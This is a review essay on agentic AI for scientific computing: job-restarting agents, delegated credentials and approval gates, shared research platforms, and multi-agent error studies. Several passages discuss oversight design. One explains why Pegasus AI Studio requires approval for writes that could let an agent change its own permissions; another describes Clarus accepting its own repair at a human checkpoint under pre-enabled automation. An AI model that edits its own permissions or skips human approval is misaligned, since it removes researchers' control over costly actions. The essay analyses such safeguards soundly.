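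Xie and colleagues call this event-driven continuation. The language model does not run between steps 4 and 6, however long the wait, so status reports do not fill the agent's record. The original goal and the history of earlier attempts stay in a database outside the model.

The service may deliver the same event more than once, because it is designed to repeat a message rather than risk losing one. An agent that restarts twice for one finished job could submit the follow-up simulation twice. Each event therefore has a fixed identifier, and the program that restarts the agent discards repeats. This doesn't guarantee that every outside action happens exactly once, so the agent must also check a task's identifier before it acts.

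### Nineteen rounds on four supercomputers

Xie and colleagues tested the choice of machine on four production supercomputers at three centres. In each of nineteen rounds, they sent the same job to every suitable option within seconds and recorded which copy finished first. The 83 jobs only waited for three or five minutes, so nearly all the differences in completion time came from the queues. The table gives completion times and the delay relative to the fastest copy, in seconds.

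| Policy | Median completion | Mean completion | Median delay | 95th-percentile delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the machine named Delta | 227 | 1,422 | 42 | 5,873 |
| Use the shortest queue | 322 | 738 | 4 | 3,000 |
| Diamond Agent's estimate | 196 | 817 | 4 | 3,000 |
| Fastest copy, known afterwards | 194 | 281 | 0 | 0 |

Diamond Agent cut the median delay from 42 seconds to 4, but a simple rule of joining the shortest queue did equally well on that measure and had a lower mean completion time. Most of the benefit seems to come from checking the queues rather than from the estimate. Bad choices also led to long delays. A delay of 3,000 seconds is 50 minutes, for a job that runs for five minutes at most, though with only nineteen rounds this figure depends on one or two of them.

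In a separate test on job sizes, a reasonable request made a training job take longer. The language model proposed between one and four graphics processors, and the service chose four. The job would run faster on four, but it waited so long for them that it took 345 seconds on average, compared with 58 on a single processor.

Recovery worked in the cases tried. When three of four jobs had finished and the fourth was still queued on another machine, the service moved it, and all four were done in about 32 minutes. When the researchers cut off access to a machine, the service submitted a replacement job 34 seconds after detecting the loss.

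Only two runs tested restarting the agent itself. Claude Code submitted a job to fine-tune an image model and restarted when the job finished 37 minutes later. Codex did the same on another machine, restarting after 84 minutes. Neither made any status requests while waiting. Checking every five minutes would have taken 8 requests for Claude Code and 17 for Codex. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary script could also have monitored the jobs. Their contribution is a single service that combines job monitoring, memory and restarts, and works across computing centres.

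### Where to put the authority

*Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* calls identity and delegated authorisation the most-cited obstacle for agents at scientific facilities. An agent needs permission to act for a scientist at several institutions while the scientist is away, without holding broad credentials that last for months.

One option is to give the agent its own access, as with an OpenAaaS orchestrator, which has its own key. This can keep the agent's actions separate from the researcher's in the logs, and a facility could grant the agent fewer permissions than the researcher. But the facility then has to decide what this new kind of user may do and who is responsible for its actions. *AISAC* (2025), a multi-agent research assistant, uses membership of an institutional group to decide who may call a partner's agents. Membership offers no formal assurance about how the partner's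 agent behaves or where its output came from. Academy had weaker access control in 2025. Any program with access to an exchange could send messages to any agent on it, and Pauloski and colleagues left finer control over who may call whom to future work.

Another option is to let the agent act as the user. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a web-based workspace in which coding agents build and repair scientific workflows. The researcher logs in through her university and gets a private environment with a fresh scheduler token. Every agent in it runs under her identity, so the scheduler treats an agent's job as hers. Pegasus, an established workflow system, plans the steps and retries failures, and HTCondor, an established scheduler, assigns the jobs to machines. Neither needed modification. Thareja and colleagues argue that an agent that controls a facility's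 resources directly must either reproduce the facility's rules on identity, allocation and accounting or work around them.

The agent acts as the user, which limits it to her privileges, but these may far exceed what the task requires. By default, Studio therefore lets the agent edit files in her workflow and data folders without asking, but requires approval before it writes anywhere else and before every workflow submission. The developers added the rule about other folders because a write to the agent's own configuration could change its permissions.

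In a reconstruction of the Event Horizon Telescope's black hole images, two runs failed because three of the four software containers were missing. The agent read the failure reports and, with the user's approval, rebuilt the containers, fixing three other faults along the way. The next run completed all 55 jobs in under nine minutes, less than an hour after the first failure. This example shows that an agent can make a substantial repair without access of its own, but the developers chose it themselves, and Studio's users so far are mostly its developers and their collaborators.

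The remaining weakness is that it can be hard to tell whether the researcher or the agent wrote a command. If a job wastes a month's allocation, the scheduler's record lists the researcher's name either way. Studio always keeps usage figures such as the length of each tool call, which might help to tell them apart, but it records the commands and the conversation only for users who have agreed.

Jefferson Lab, a US nuclear physics laboratory, has a stricter proposal. *Toward FAIR and AI-Ready Data* (Panta, Sawatzky and colleagues, 2026) examines the data systems of the lab's GlueX experiment and sets out the controls that agents would need there. An agent could read and search widely within what its user is allowed to see. To process data, however, it could only request a registered workflow with a fixed version, an identified software environment, limits on its parameters and an owner who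 has scientific authority over it. Each request would carry a short-lived credential that identifies both the human and the agent. An agent normally couldn't approve a calibration or delete managed data.

For the alloy search, the computing centre might register version 3 of its strength simulation under the name of the scientist who maintains it. The orchestrator could choose a composition and a temperature within set bounds, but could not submit a script. This would protect the centre better than Studio's approach does, because nobody would have to judge unfamiliar code before approving it. It would also have slowed the black hole repair. Under the Jefferson Lab rules, an agent could have diagnosed the missing containers and proposed new ones, but the owner would presumably have had to approve the changed software environment before another run.

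Diamond Agent is closest to Studio here. Its service uses access the user has authorised and keeps passwords and tokens out of the model's prompt. But the submitted code runs with the researcher's permissions on each machine, and Xie and colleagues do not isolate it.

The Jefferson Lab controls are a design, and nobody has tested them with a working agent. The laboratory also needs to improve how it manages data and software first. Panta and colleagues rated GlueX against fifteen widely used principles for managing scientific data and found that it fully met none of them. They could not trace the installed version of the experiment's simulation manager to an identifiable release.

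### What can change in a week

The 84-minute pause is the longest that Xie and colleagues report for an agent. Suppose the alloy researcher's agent submits a batch of simulations and next runs a week later, a pause 120 times as long. By then the centre may have updated its simulation program, a laboratory may have recalibrated an instrument, the queues will have changed, and the researcher may want something else. The systems differ in which of these they recheck.

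| What changes | Academy | Diamond Agent | Pegasus AI Studio | Jefferson Lab proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A service's version | Leaves it to the application | Checks that the machine is reachable and supports the job's container | Checks the workflow's settings against the site before a run | Would fix the version in advance |
| A calibration | Leaves it to the application | No specific check | No specific check | Would record which data and validity times the agent used |
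| The queue | Leaves it to the application | Checks about every three minutes and can move waiting jobs | Leaves queueing to the scheduler and shows the agent each job's state | Leaves it to existing workflow managers |
| The researcher's goal | Leaves it to the application | Restores the original goal | Asks the user before each submission | Would need a person's approval for consequential changes |

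Diamond Agent handles the queue best of the four, and the queue is also the easiest to check because schedulers publish their state. If the service restarts, it reconnects to the running jobs and rebuilds its view of the machines. It needs its record of the goal to connect the simulations to their purpose, but that record can become outdated. If the researcher learned on Wednesday that the part will only reach 900 °C, the agent will still restart with the goal of 1,000 °C unless someone updates it. She may notice the error if she reads Studio's request for approval. Studio also issues a new scheduler token at the start of each session, so it does not depend on last week's credential, but no published test covers a university withdrawing her access during a task.

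Several of the faults in Studio's case studies came from software that had changed or gone stale. In an old weather-radar workflow, a leftover catalogue file overrode the current one without warning, and a program from the newer host system ran inside an older container and crashed the jobs. In the black hole workflow, the address of an archived software package no longer worked. These faults did limited harm because they stopped the run, which gave the agent a failure to investigate.

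Changes that don't break the run are worse. Suppose the agent simulates five alloys before the week's pause and three afterwards, and the centre's new release predicts strengths 15 megapascals (MPa) higher for every alloy. The best of the first five comes out at 410 MPa and the best of the last three at 418, so the agent ranks the later alloy first. Every job succeeded and each number is correct for its release, but another laboratory that simulates all eight alloys with either release will rank that alloy second, by 7 MPa. It could find the reason only if the agent had recorded which release produced each result.

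Calibrations raise the same problem. GlueX's calibration database never overwrites an old value, and programs look up values by experimental run, named calibration variation and point in time. If an agent processes half its runs on Monday and the rest a week later, using the latest values each time, it may analyse one experiment with two calibrations. It can avoid this by using the values as of the first Monday throughout, but then it will also keep any error that the laboratory corrected during the week. Keeping the old values makes the analysis easier to reproduce, but the new ones may be more accurate, so someone with scientific authority has to choose. The agent can at least compare the two when it restarts and report the difference, though none of the published systems does this.

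When records come from several laboratories, even that comparison may not be possible. Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues (2025), in *A Grassroots Network and Community Roadmap for Interconnected Autonomous Science Laboratories*, point out that current systems cannot automatically reconcile differences in how laboratories calibrate their equipment. At GlueX, published figures for the precision of one detector date from before an upgrade, and Panta and colleagues note that papers rarely state which runs their figures apply to. A physicist would ask a colleague, but an agent that finds only the paper cannot tell that the figure is out of date.

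### Remembering is different from improving

Persistence and self-improvement are easy to confuse because both depend on stored history. *The (R)evolution of Scientific Workflows in the Agentic AI Era* (Shin, Souza and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them using a notation in which δ is the rule that determines a workflow's next step. In a static workflow, the next step is δ(state, input). An adaptive workflow also uses observations, such as a full queue, so its next step is δ(state, input, observation). In both, the rule stays the same. A learning workflow uses its history *H* to change the rule, so that δ<sub>new</sub> = *L*(δ<sub>old</sub>, *H*), where *L* is the learning method.

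Saving the state for a week and loading it again does not change δ. Diamond Agent's service is persistent and adaptive in this sense. It can use running times from earlier jobs in its estimates, but people designed the estimation method, which stays the same even if the service repeatedly picks bad queues. Xie and colleagues list learning from past runs as future work.

Studio accumulates experience through its developers, who maintain a shared collection of instructions for the agents. The collection includes a table of known failures with their causes and fixes, and the developers add to it as they trace new ones. Each installation uses a fixed revision, which an administrator can advance or roll back. An earlier arrangement with two copies went wrong when they gave agents conflicting instructions about which container system to use. Studio also records whether a rerun succeeds after an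 agent's advice and asks the user if the advice helped, but Thareja and colleagues had collected no answers from users when they wrote. They want this evidence before they let agents resubmit repaired workflows without approval.

The materials search on Academy comes nearest to self-improvement, because it is designed to periodically retrain the model that proposes candidates, using the results so far. This retraining is part of the application, and Academy would run an agent the same way if it never learned. The three-hour trace counts tasks and processors, so it cannot show whether the candidates improved over time.

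Self-improvement would also be hard to reconcile with the Jefferson Lab rules, which give each registered workflow a fixed version. A workflow that rewrote its own procedure would no longer be the one its owner had registered. The laboratory could treat every learned change as a new version that the owner must approve. This would keep results traceable, but the workflow could improve only as fast as the owner could review its changes.

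## SciMaster and Clarus: platforms that accumulate research workflows

Pegasus AI Studio's developers collect failures and fixes by hand, for a small group of users. A platform that runs the work of many laboratories could collect far more of these and change everyone's tools at once. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bohrium + SciMaster*, describe a platform built to do this. Their group includes the Beijing company DP Technology, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and ten other institutions, and they say the platform has millions of users.

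### Three layers on one platform

Bohrium, the bottom layer, offers reading, computing and experiments as services. Science Navigator searches papers and patents and links each fact it extracts to its source. Lebesgue sends computing jobs to cloud machines, supercomputers or specialised AI chips. UniLabOS runs laboratory instruments within set limits, and people oversee the riskier operations. A registry lists each tool's version, inputs, outputs and software dependencies, so the whole alloy search could in principle run on the platform.

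The middle layer contains reusable scientific components, including models trained on molecules and materials, open-source simulation programs from the DeepModeling community, and SciencePedia, an encyclopedia that explains the reasoning behind its entries. A general model named Innovator is supposed to interpret questions and propose plans, but it was still in development in December 2025.

SciMaster, the top layer, is the orchestrator. It checks results before later steps use them, and it saves hypotheses and intermediate results as numbered versions so a researcher can go back to an earlier version. In a typical workflow, candidates come from the literature, simulations eliminate most of them, and a laboratory tests the rest.

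Zhang and colleagues use "master agent" to mean a workflow that has become relatively mature, reliable and widely reused, whereas in OpenAaaS the Master Agent is the orchestrator. They present eleven master agents but label six of them prototypes. Only two, including one prototype, were open for online evaluation at the time.

### One case from request to result

The best-documented of the eleven is PhysMaster, which handles theoretical and computational physics. In *Automated Extraction of Collins–Soper Kernel from Lattice QCD*, Tan, Miao and colleagues (2026) used it to calculate the Collins–Soper kernel, *K*. Quarks inside particles such as protons move sideways as well as along the particle's direction of travel, and the description of this sideways motion changes with the energy scale. *K* is the rate of that change, which physicists need when they combine experiments done at different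 energies.

Physicists can calculate *K* with lattice QCD, a method that simulates the strong nuclear force on a grid of points in space and time. The simulation data already existed, and the task was to analyse them:

1. A "clarifier" agent turned the request into a list of subtasks, with the expected outputs and the physical constraints that any answer had to meet.
2. PhysMaster assembled a library of relevant results, including those from an earlier analysis of the same data by conventional methods.
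3. A "supervisor" agent assigned subtasks and scored attempts, while a "theoretician" agent derived equations and wrote and ran code.
4. The theoretician fitted the simulated signals, removed distortions that come from the grid, and replaced the noisy tail of the data with a smooth curve. This gave a wave function *f* for each momentum *P* of the particle.
5. It compared the wave functions at two momenta using *K* ≈ ln[*H*₂*f*₁ / (*H*₁*f*₂)] / ln(*P*₁/*P*₂), where *H*₁ and *H*₂ are correction factors from theory. It then extrapolated the answer to infinite momentum, where the remaining error in this formula vanishes.
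6. PhysMaster compared the result with the earlier analysis and with theory, and wrote a report.

The supervisor uses Monte Carlo tree search to choose among attempts. Each approach to a subtask is a branch, and the supervisor extends the branch with the highest value of *Q*/*N* + *C*√(ln *N*<sub>parent</sub>/*N*). Here *Q* is the branch's total reward, *N* is the number of visits to it, *N*<sub>parent</sub> is the number of visits to its parent branch, and *C* sets how much the search favours less-visited branches. For example, if one fitting method has 6 points from ten visits and another has 1 point from two, out of twelve visits in all, then with *C* = 1 they score 1.10 and 1.61. The supervisor therefore extends the second method, despite its lower average reward.

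For a separation of four grid steps, PhysMaster's value of *K* agreed with the earlier analysis within the margins of error. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the library contained the earlier results and the supervisor uses library evidence to score attempts. The search could therefore have favoured fits that gave the expected answer, although nothing shows that it did. PhysMaster then obtained stable values at separations of up to about one femtometre, where the signal normally fades. But Tan and colleagues supplied the formula for that step and acknowledge that the result depends on it.

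Zhang and colleagues report that this analysis used to take about a month of manual work and took PhysMaster less than a day. Tan and colleagues report a reduction from months to a few hours. Going from a month to a day is a speed-up of about 30 times, while going from, for example, three months to three hours would be more than 700 times. Neither group explains how the times were measured, or whether the shorter ones include preparing the task and checking the answer. The original researchers may also have had to work out the method, whereas PhysMaster could start from their results. Timing a physicist who repeated the analysis with the same library would give a fairer baseline.

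The measures for the other ten workflows differ too much to put in one table. PaSaMaster takes about three minutes to do a literature search that took a researcher two or three hours, and PharmMaster cuts a study of drug patents from about ten days to less than one. SurveyMaster produces a draft survey in four hours, compared with at least a month of work by one or two researchers. OPT-Master's main figure is a gain in accuracy, and the workflow for fluid simulations has no overall figure. The time savings may well be large, but Zhang and colleagues don't explain how any of them were measured.

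### Improvement through use

Zhang and colleagues aim for a process they call a "flywheel". The platform logs tool calls, model requests, intermediate results, failures, costs and the outcomes of checks. Developers can then use these records to revise the platform. They can change routing rules, workflow templates and checks quickly, but knowledge bases and models take longer. For example, if the logs showed that a strength simulation often crashed on titanium-rich alloys, the developers could route those jobs to another program for every user.

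The current design includes logging, but much of the learning is still only planned. ML-Master, the workflow for machine-learning experiments, reuses its failed attempts within the same run. Zhang and colleagues describe learning from the accumulated records of many users as exploratory. The signals are noisy, it is hard to tell which tool in a long chain caused a success or failure, and users in different fields want different things.

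Because fields differ, it matters who approves a change. Suppose a new routing rule raises the number of successful jobs from 80 to 85 out of 100, but lowers it from nine to five among the ten metallurgy jobs. A developer who checks only the total will release the rule, and the metallurgists will discover the problem only when their jobs fail. Zhang and colleagues refer to human oversight and say that contributors can review SciencePedia entries. They do not say who must approve a change to a shared workflow or describe a way for a user to refuse one.

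They also don't report testing the same task at two dates. The before-and-after times compare people with agents, so they don't measure whether the platform is improving. Measuring that would require saving a copy of the platform in January, for example, and comparing it with the July version on tasks new to both.

Both versions would need the same language model. EvoMaster, a later framework from the SciMaster group, averaged 58.02% on ten benchmarks with GPT-5.4 and 63.65% with GLM-5.2, using the same tools, prompts and workflow (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, *EvoMaster*, 2026). A platform that upgraded its model between January and July could gain as much without having learned anything from its users.

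After each study, EvoMaster distils the record into knowledge, skills or parts of a workflow meant for reuse in later studies. It beat the coding agent Codex by an average of almost 18 percentage points across benchmarks with the same language model, but Zhu and colleagues describe these results as mainly evidence of breadth. They also ran it for 24 hours on two benchmark problems, and its results improved over that time. This is improvement within a study, and a laboratory deciding whether to share its records would want to know whether earlier studies improve later ones.

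The current version of PhysMaster also keeps general lessons from finished tasks, which *Advancing and Evaluating AI Agents for Frontier Physics Research* (Miao, Jin and colleagues, 2025) calls "cross-task wisdom". In the paper's test on 100 tasks adapted from papers in *Physical Review Letters*, PhysMaster scored 51.08 out of 100, against 48.62 for Codex and 44.76 for a simple agent loop, all with GPT-5.4. It left fewer parts of the tasks unanswered than the simple loop. But PhysMaster also explored several solutions at a time and had a separate critic, so these comparisons cannot isolate the effect of lessons from earlier tasks.

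### Clarus: a team for each project

On SciMaster, experience would accumulate as better workflows. In *Clarus* (June 2026), Guo, Chen and colleagues present a platform that accumulates it as records of who did what and how well. They argue that collaboration between strangers breaks down when nobody can verify another participant's abilities, trace their work or give them proper credit. An "agent" in Clarus may be an AI system, a person, a team or a laboratory.

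A Clarus project starts with a research goal. Clarus can look for participants through Holos, a separate network for finding and connecting agents, or let agents recruit collaborators openly. Each agent has a profile listing its abilities, permissions and track record. The team then works in six phases: finding a promising question, checking it against earlier work, designing the study, writing the code, running the experiments and assembling the paper.

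Within each phase, Clarus breaks the work into subtasks and assigns each to an agent by matching listed abilities or having a language model choose. Agents submit their results with logs, supporting evidence and a claim about what they contributed. An audit then checks the work. It may run fixed checks (such as whether a file is empty), use a language model to judge the content, or compare independent answers to the same subtask. The agents divide the credit by voting, taking turns or using an arbitrator, and the audit results can change their shares.

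After the project, Clarus updates each agent's record, which influences who gets chosen next time. This could reward reliable agents, but it could also lock in early winners. Suppose an agent gains one point per successful project and the platform always picks the agent with the most points. The first agent to succeed then gets all the later projects, even if a rival is just as good. The design allows other scoring rules, including penalties for problems found in audits. Guo and colleagues list manipulated reputations, collusion and fake identities among the problems they have not solved.

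They evaluated Clarus on a single project, which was to build a benchmark of how well agent software preserves a user's personality and write a conference paper about it. Eight agents worked on 30 subtasks and produced 128 files, and the system logged 589 events. During the experiments, the audit agent gave one subtask a score of zero because the origin of some software components was unclear and there was too little evidence. Clarus paused the phase, proposed a repair and drew up a new plan for the experiments.

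Unlike a passive log, the audit changed the plan, but no person approved the new one. Automatic decisions had been turned on before the project began, so Clarus accepted its own recommendation at what the interface labels a human checkpoint. For a paper about software, skipping human review may be a reasonable way to save time. If the repair had involved a week on the computing centre's machines, the alloy researcher would probably have wanted to see it first.

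Guo and colleagues call the run an illustrative walkthrough and do not claim that it proves the quality of the research. The run covered only one project, so there was no later team selection for the new records to improve. The part of Clarus meant to connect laboratory equipment was a mock-up.

### Control on a shared platform

Below are the answers to the five questions about control for each platform. The Clarus entries on outside resources describe its design, which nobody has yet tried with real equipment.

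| Question | Bohrium and SciMaster | Clarus |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the data? | The platform holds its shared collections and execution logs, though jobs can run on an institution's own cluster | The project workspace holds files and logs, while owners keep private data and equipment |
| Who decides what code runs? | SciMaster selects registered tools, and the platform enforces quotas and limits | The project's planning rules assign the work, and owners set limits on their resources |
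| Who issues credentials? | The platform controls access | Agents carry verifiable credentials, and owners grant temporary access that they can revoke |
| Who sees the requests? | The platform logs them, but its published description doesn't say who may read the logs | The project room displays tasks, agent activity and logs |
| Who accepts the result? | Automatic checks apply at each stage, under goals and criteria that people set | Audit agents check each phase, with a human decision if the project requires one |

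Zhang and colleagues call their collection of agents "federated" because independent developers build them to common specifications. They use the term more loosely than in federated governance, where each organisation runs its own agents under agreed rules. The developers on Bohrium are independent but rely on the same registry, access controls and logs.

### The case for a common platform

Suppose forty research groups use the literature service that mistook 1,000 kelvin for 1,000 °C. If they all work on one platform, the operator can find every run that called the faulty version, trace the wrong temperature into later filters and simulations, fix the service and warn all forty groups. In a federated system such as OpenAaaS, tracing the error would depend on each provider's own logs.

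A common platform also helps developers maintain tools and researchers compare them. A simulation program that crashes twice a year in one laboratory may crash every day across a thousand, which gives its developers enough cases to find the cause. Researchers can run two programs on the same machines under the same cost limits and see which works better. A small laboratory gets access to software and equipment that it could not maintain itself. Zhang and colleagues report that the platform already charges for some services by use or subscription.

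### The federated objection

When one operator maintains a tool for forty groups, a mistaken correction would reach all of them at once, as would a flawed procedure that the platform had learned from its logs. The operator can also retire a program while a laboratory is halfway through a comparison that depends on it. The laboratory could object, but if its workflows and records are all on the platform, leaving may be worse for it than accepting the change.

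An operator that controls every login can also cut off a user over an unpaid bill, a change in the law or a commercial dispute. The user then loses the literature service, the computing and the instruments at once. With separate providers, the alloy researcher might lose the cluster but could still search the literature.

Guo and colleagues argue that a network should standardise how participants find, authorise and audit a resource, but leave safety rules and private data with its owner. If a platform insisted on central control, owners might not agree to share the most valuable resources, such as the industrial laboratory's alloy table. However, Clarus keeps project records and reputations in a shared system, and whoever runs that system would have considerable influence over who gets work. Guo and colleagues leave federation for future research.

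### Who owns the records

The logs may become a platform's most valuable asset. A record of the alloy search would contain the researcher's questions, the database's answers, and every composition that failed. Competitors would pay for the list of failed compositions so they could avoid repeating the same failures. The researcher, her university, the service providers and the operator could each claim some right to the record.

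Zhang and colleagues do not say who owns these records, who can export or delete them, or whether users must agree before developers learn from them. They suggest that groups with confidential work could run the platform privately and share only minimal information, such as whether a workflow succeeded and which steps needed a person. This would protect the alloy compositions, but developers would learn less, because knowing that a simulation failed is much less useful than knowing which alloy made it fail.

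A record is harder to delete once a platform has learned from it. If the researcher withdraws her logs in June, the operator can erase the files, but a routing rule or model based on them may stay in use and help her competitors. To undo this, the operator would need to know which records had contributed to which change. Clarus keeps a tamper-evident history of each project, which could help establish where a result came from but would not determine who may use that history.

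A laboratory could limit its dependence by negotiating terms before it joins. It could keep its own copy of its logs in a format that other software can read, insist on notice before a tool changes, and ask to stay on a fixed version until its own staff have tested the new one. But a laboratory that stays on the old literature service also keeps the misread temperature, so the operator should be able to tell the laboratory about a known error without forcing the update.

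## Coordination experiments: whether an orchestrator contains errors

Somebody has to find the fault in a tool before a warning about it can help. In the alloy search, the orchestrator has the first chance to find it, because it receives every result before the next step uses it. How much this protects the researcher depends on which errors the orchestrator can detect.

### How errors add up

Suppose an answer depends on six services in a row, each of which is right 95% of the time. All six are right in 0.95⁶ of cases, or 73.5%, so about one answer in four contains an error even though each service looks reliable on its own. A real service could be much worse, because OpenAaaS enforces no quality standard.

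Now suppose the orchestrator checks each result, catches half of the errors and orders one retry for each error it catches. A step succeeds if the first attempt is right (0.95), or if it is wrong but the orchestrator catches the error and the retry is right (0.05 × 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.02375). Each step then succeeds 97.4% of the time, and the whole six-step chain succeeds 0.97375⁶ = 85.2% of the time.

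So even a mediocre check is worth having, but this calculation assumes that the orchestrator never rejects a correct result. If it rejected one in ten, the chain would be right 82.8% of the time, and retries would rise from 2.5% of steps to 12%. The extra retries matter little for a quick literature query but could add weeks to a chain that includes long simulations.

The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, so a mistake in one place doesn't make a mistake elsewhere more likely. This is doubtful when the services and the orchestrator run on the same language model. If the model tends to read an unlabelled "1,000" in a table as degrees Celsius, the literature service will misread it, the orchestrator will miss the error, and a retry will repeat it. If 60% of errors are of this kind and the orchestrator catches half of the rest, the chain is right only 78.2% of the time, and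 checking adds 4.7 percentage points instead of 11.7.

Shared errors can also make a chain right more often. If all six services failed on exactly the same questions, the chain would be right 95% of the time. But its failures would be harder to detect, because the services would agree when they were wrong.

### One agent against several

Extra agents also cost money, which a researcher could instead spend on giving one agent more time to think. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, a theoretical paper from 2026, describes this as a choice between scaling up one agent and scaling out to many. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared the two experimentally. The group, mostly from Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, revised the preprint in 2026 and also published the study in a journal as *Capable language models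 can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026). The revised preprint compares five designs:

- A single agent does everything in one loop.
- Three independent agents work separately, and a program joins their outputs without comparing them.
- An orchestrator directs three sub-agents for up to five rounds and combines their work (the "centralized" design).
- Three agents debate for three rounds and settle on an answer.
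- A hybrid has an orchestrator, but its sub-agents can also message each other.

The researchers tested these designs on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest of which was GPT-5. One model was no longer available for two of the sets, which left 260 combinations. Every design used the same prompts and tools. The table shows changes relative to the single agent's success rate, so +80.8% means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

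| Tasks | Single agent's success rate | Change with an orchestrator | Change with independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

All four multi-agent designs did worse than the single agent on planning and software repair. The software and command-line results are less certain, because each combination covered only 20 tasks and had a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

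Kim and colleagues attribute the two extremes to how well the work divides. In financial analysis, one sub-agent can read news about a merger while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations. In Minecraft, making a wall means looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall, which are all quick steps. The orchestrator gave one sub-agent the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting. Only the third job was necessary, and the messages between the agents used effort the task needed.

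The alloy search has both kinds of work. The orchestrator could ask three literature agents about titanium, zirconium and hafnium at the same time, but it can't write the database filter until it has their answers.

It is unclear whether the designs used equal numbers of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Kim and colleagues say they gave every design the same number on average. But they also report 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens for the single agent and 21.5 for the orchestrated design, while the two had almost the same success rate. That could only happen if the orchestrated design used about three times as many tokens. If so, the single agent did well with fewer tokens, and the case for extra agents is weaker than it appears from the table.

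### What "17 times the errors" measures

The study reports error amplification factors of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for the orchestrated design. Kim and colleagues estimated these factors from records of the runs, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause, not of the increase in wrong answers. They put the ratio of failed tasks, compared with a single agent, at only about 1.1 to 1.3.

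A simple average of the six sets of tasks gives a similar result. The single agent failed 54.5% of the time, the orchestrated design 56.1% and the independent agents about 62%. An orchestrator therefore seems to contain most of the errors that extra agents introduce, but on average it does no better than a single agent.

Orchestration also reduced some kinds of error more than others. Omissions, where an agent forgets something established earlier, fell from a baseline of 15.8–25.2% to 8.3%. Numerical drift, which includes rounding and unit-conversion mistakes, fell only from 20.9–24.1% to 18.3%. A missing fact may be easier to notice than a plausible wrong number, such as the misread 1,000 kelvin.

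Using different models for the orchestrator and the sub-agents might reduce shared mistakes. Kim and colleagues tried seven such mixtures on web research. On average, the mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points below a team made up entirely of the stronger model. But six of the seven paired a strong model with a weak one from the same company, so the weaker model may explain most of the loss. The only cross-company team, with Gemini 2.5 Pro directing GPT-5, scored 20 points lower, but one pairing is too little evidence to reject the idea.

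### Do stronger models still need a team?

Kim and colleagues found that extra agents help less as the single agent improves, and stop helping once it succeeds on about 45% of tasks. In 15 of 16 cases, this rule correctly predicted whether the best multi-agent design would beat the single agent. But the statistical term behind the threshold is no longer significant (*p* rises from 0.004 to 0.105) once the analysis accounts for the relation between results on the same set of tasks. The researchers present the threshold as a practical guide rather than a law.

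The experiments also included three newer models on web research. With an orchestrator, the success rate rose from 45% to 48% for GPT-5.2, from 36% to 44% for Gemini 3.0 Pro and from 34% to 48% for Gemini 3.0 Flash. The GPT-5.2 gain is small enough to be chance. The two Gemini gains suggest that newer models can still benefit from a team on work they find hard.

A test from October 2026 gave much less favourable results. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) applied the 45% rule to simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The researchers published their plan in advance and ran about 7,950 conversations with six fairly small models. In the multi-agent version, an orchestrator talked to the customer, a database agent made the changes and an adviser interpreted company policy. To keep costs comparable, the researchers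 limited how much text this version could generate, based on how much the single agent used.

The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed the basic validity checks, and tied in the other. It trailed by an average of 28 percentage points (95% confidence interval 12 to 44). In the two cases where the rule predicted a benefit, the team trailed by 13 and 22 points. Removing the text limit brought it level with the single agent at best, at 5.5 times the typical token use. The orchestrator did not measurably reduce wrongful changes to the database, which was its main purpose, and the team more often ran out of budget or did nothing.

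This team was seriously handicapped, however, because the orchestrator planned without seeing the exact format of the database agent's tools, and the database agent carried out only about a quarter of the orchestrator's orders for changes exactly as written. Yang and Shi built a fix but did not rerun the full experiment with it. The result is therefore a poor guide to how well the best possible team would perform, but a network like OpenAaaS may have a similar handicap, since an orchestrator there knows a remote agent only from its description.

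Agents also struggle to share work as equals without an orchestrator, as they may have to when no single orchestrator can span two facilities. The computer scientist Diyi Yang says in Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* that today's best coding agents "lose nearly half their capability" when they work in pairs. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models that were told to help other agents and could do so at no disadvantage to themselves. The more capable models were not reliably more cooperative.

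None of these experiments involved separate organisations or tested agents that persist or improve themselves. A researcher who needs an industrial laboratory's data must use the laboratory's service, but that service doesn't have to be an agent. The single agent in these studies also had tools, so where a fixed database query would do, the evidence favours letting the orchestrator call it directly instead of asking another agent to interpret a written request.

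### Sorting the failures

The best-known catalogue of how such teams fail comes from Cemri, Pan and colleagues, in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). In the first version, experts studied five software frameworks on 150 tasks and identified 14 kinds of failure, according to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). The collection later grew to 1,642 records from seven frameworks, as *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes. The failures fall into three groups, each easy to imagine in the alloy search:

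- Poor system design: nobody tells the literature agent which temperature unit to use.
- Misalignment between agents: the literature agent knows that its evidence covers only cast alloys but doesn't tell the orchestrator.
- Weak verification: the orchestrator accepts a simulation result without checking that the simulation finished.

Cemri and colleagues also tried clearer roles and better orchestration, but these weren't enough to solve the problem. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes their conclusion that better models would not be enough either. The failure frequencies they reported describe the frameworks of that time, but researchers still use their categories. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), for instance, applied them to a newer system and found that verification failures strongly predicted failure of the whole task.

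Later research has moved from naming the kind of failure to finding the agent and step responsible. This is more useful for repair, because the alloy researcher can't tell from the label "weak verification" which of four services to call again. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) lists several methods for locating the fault. One trains a small model on runs in which researchers deliberately inserted a fault, so they already know which agent and step caused the failure.

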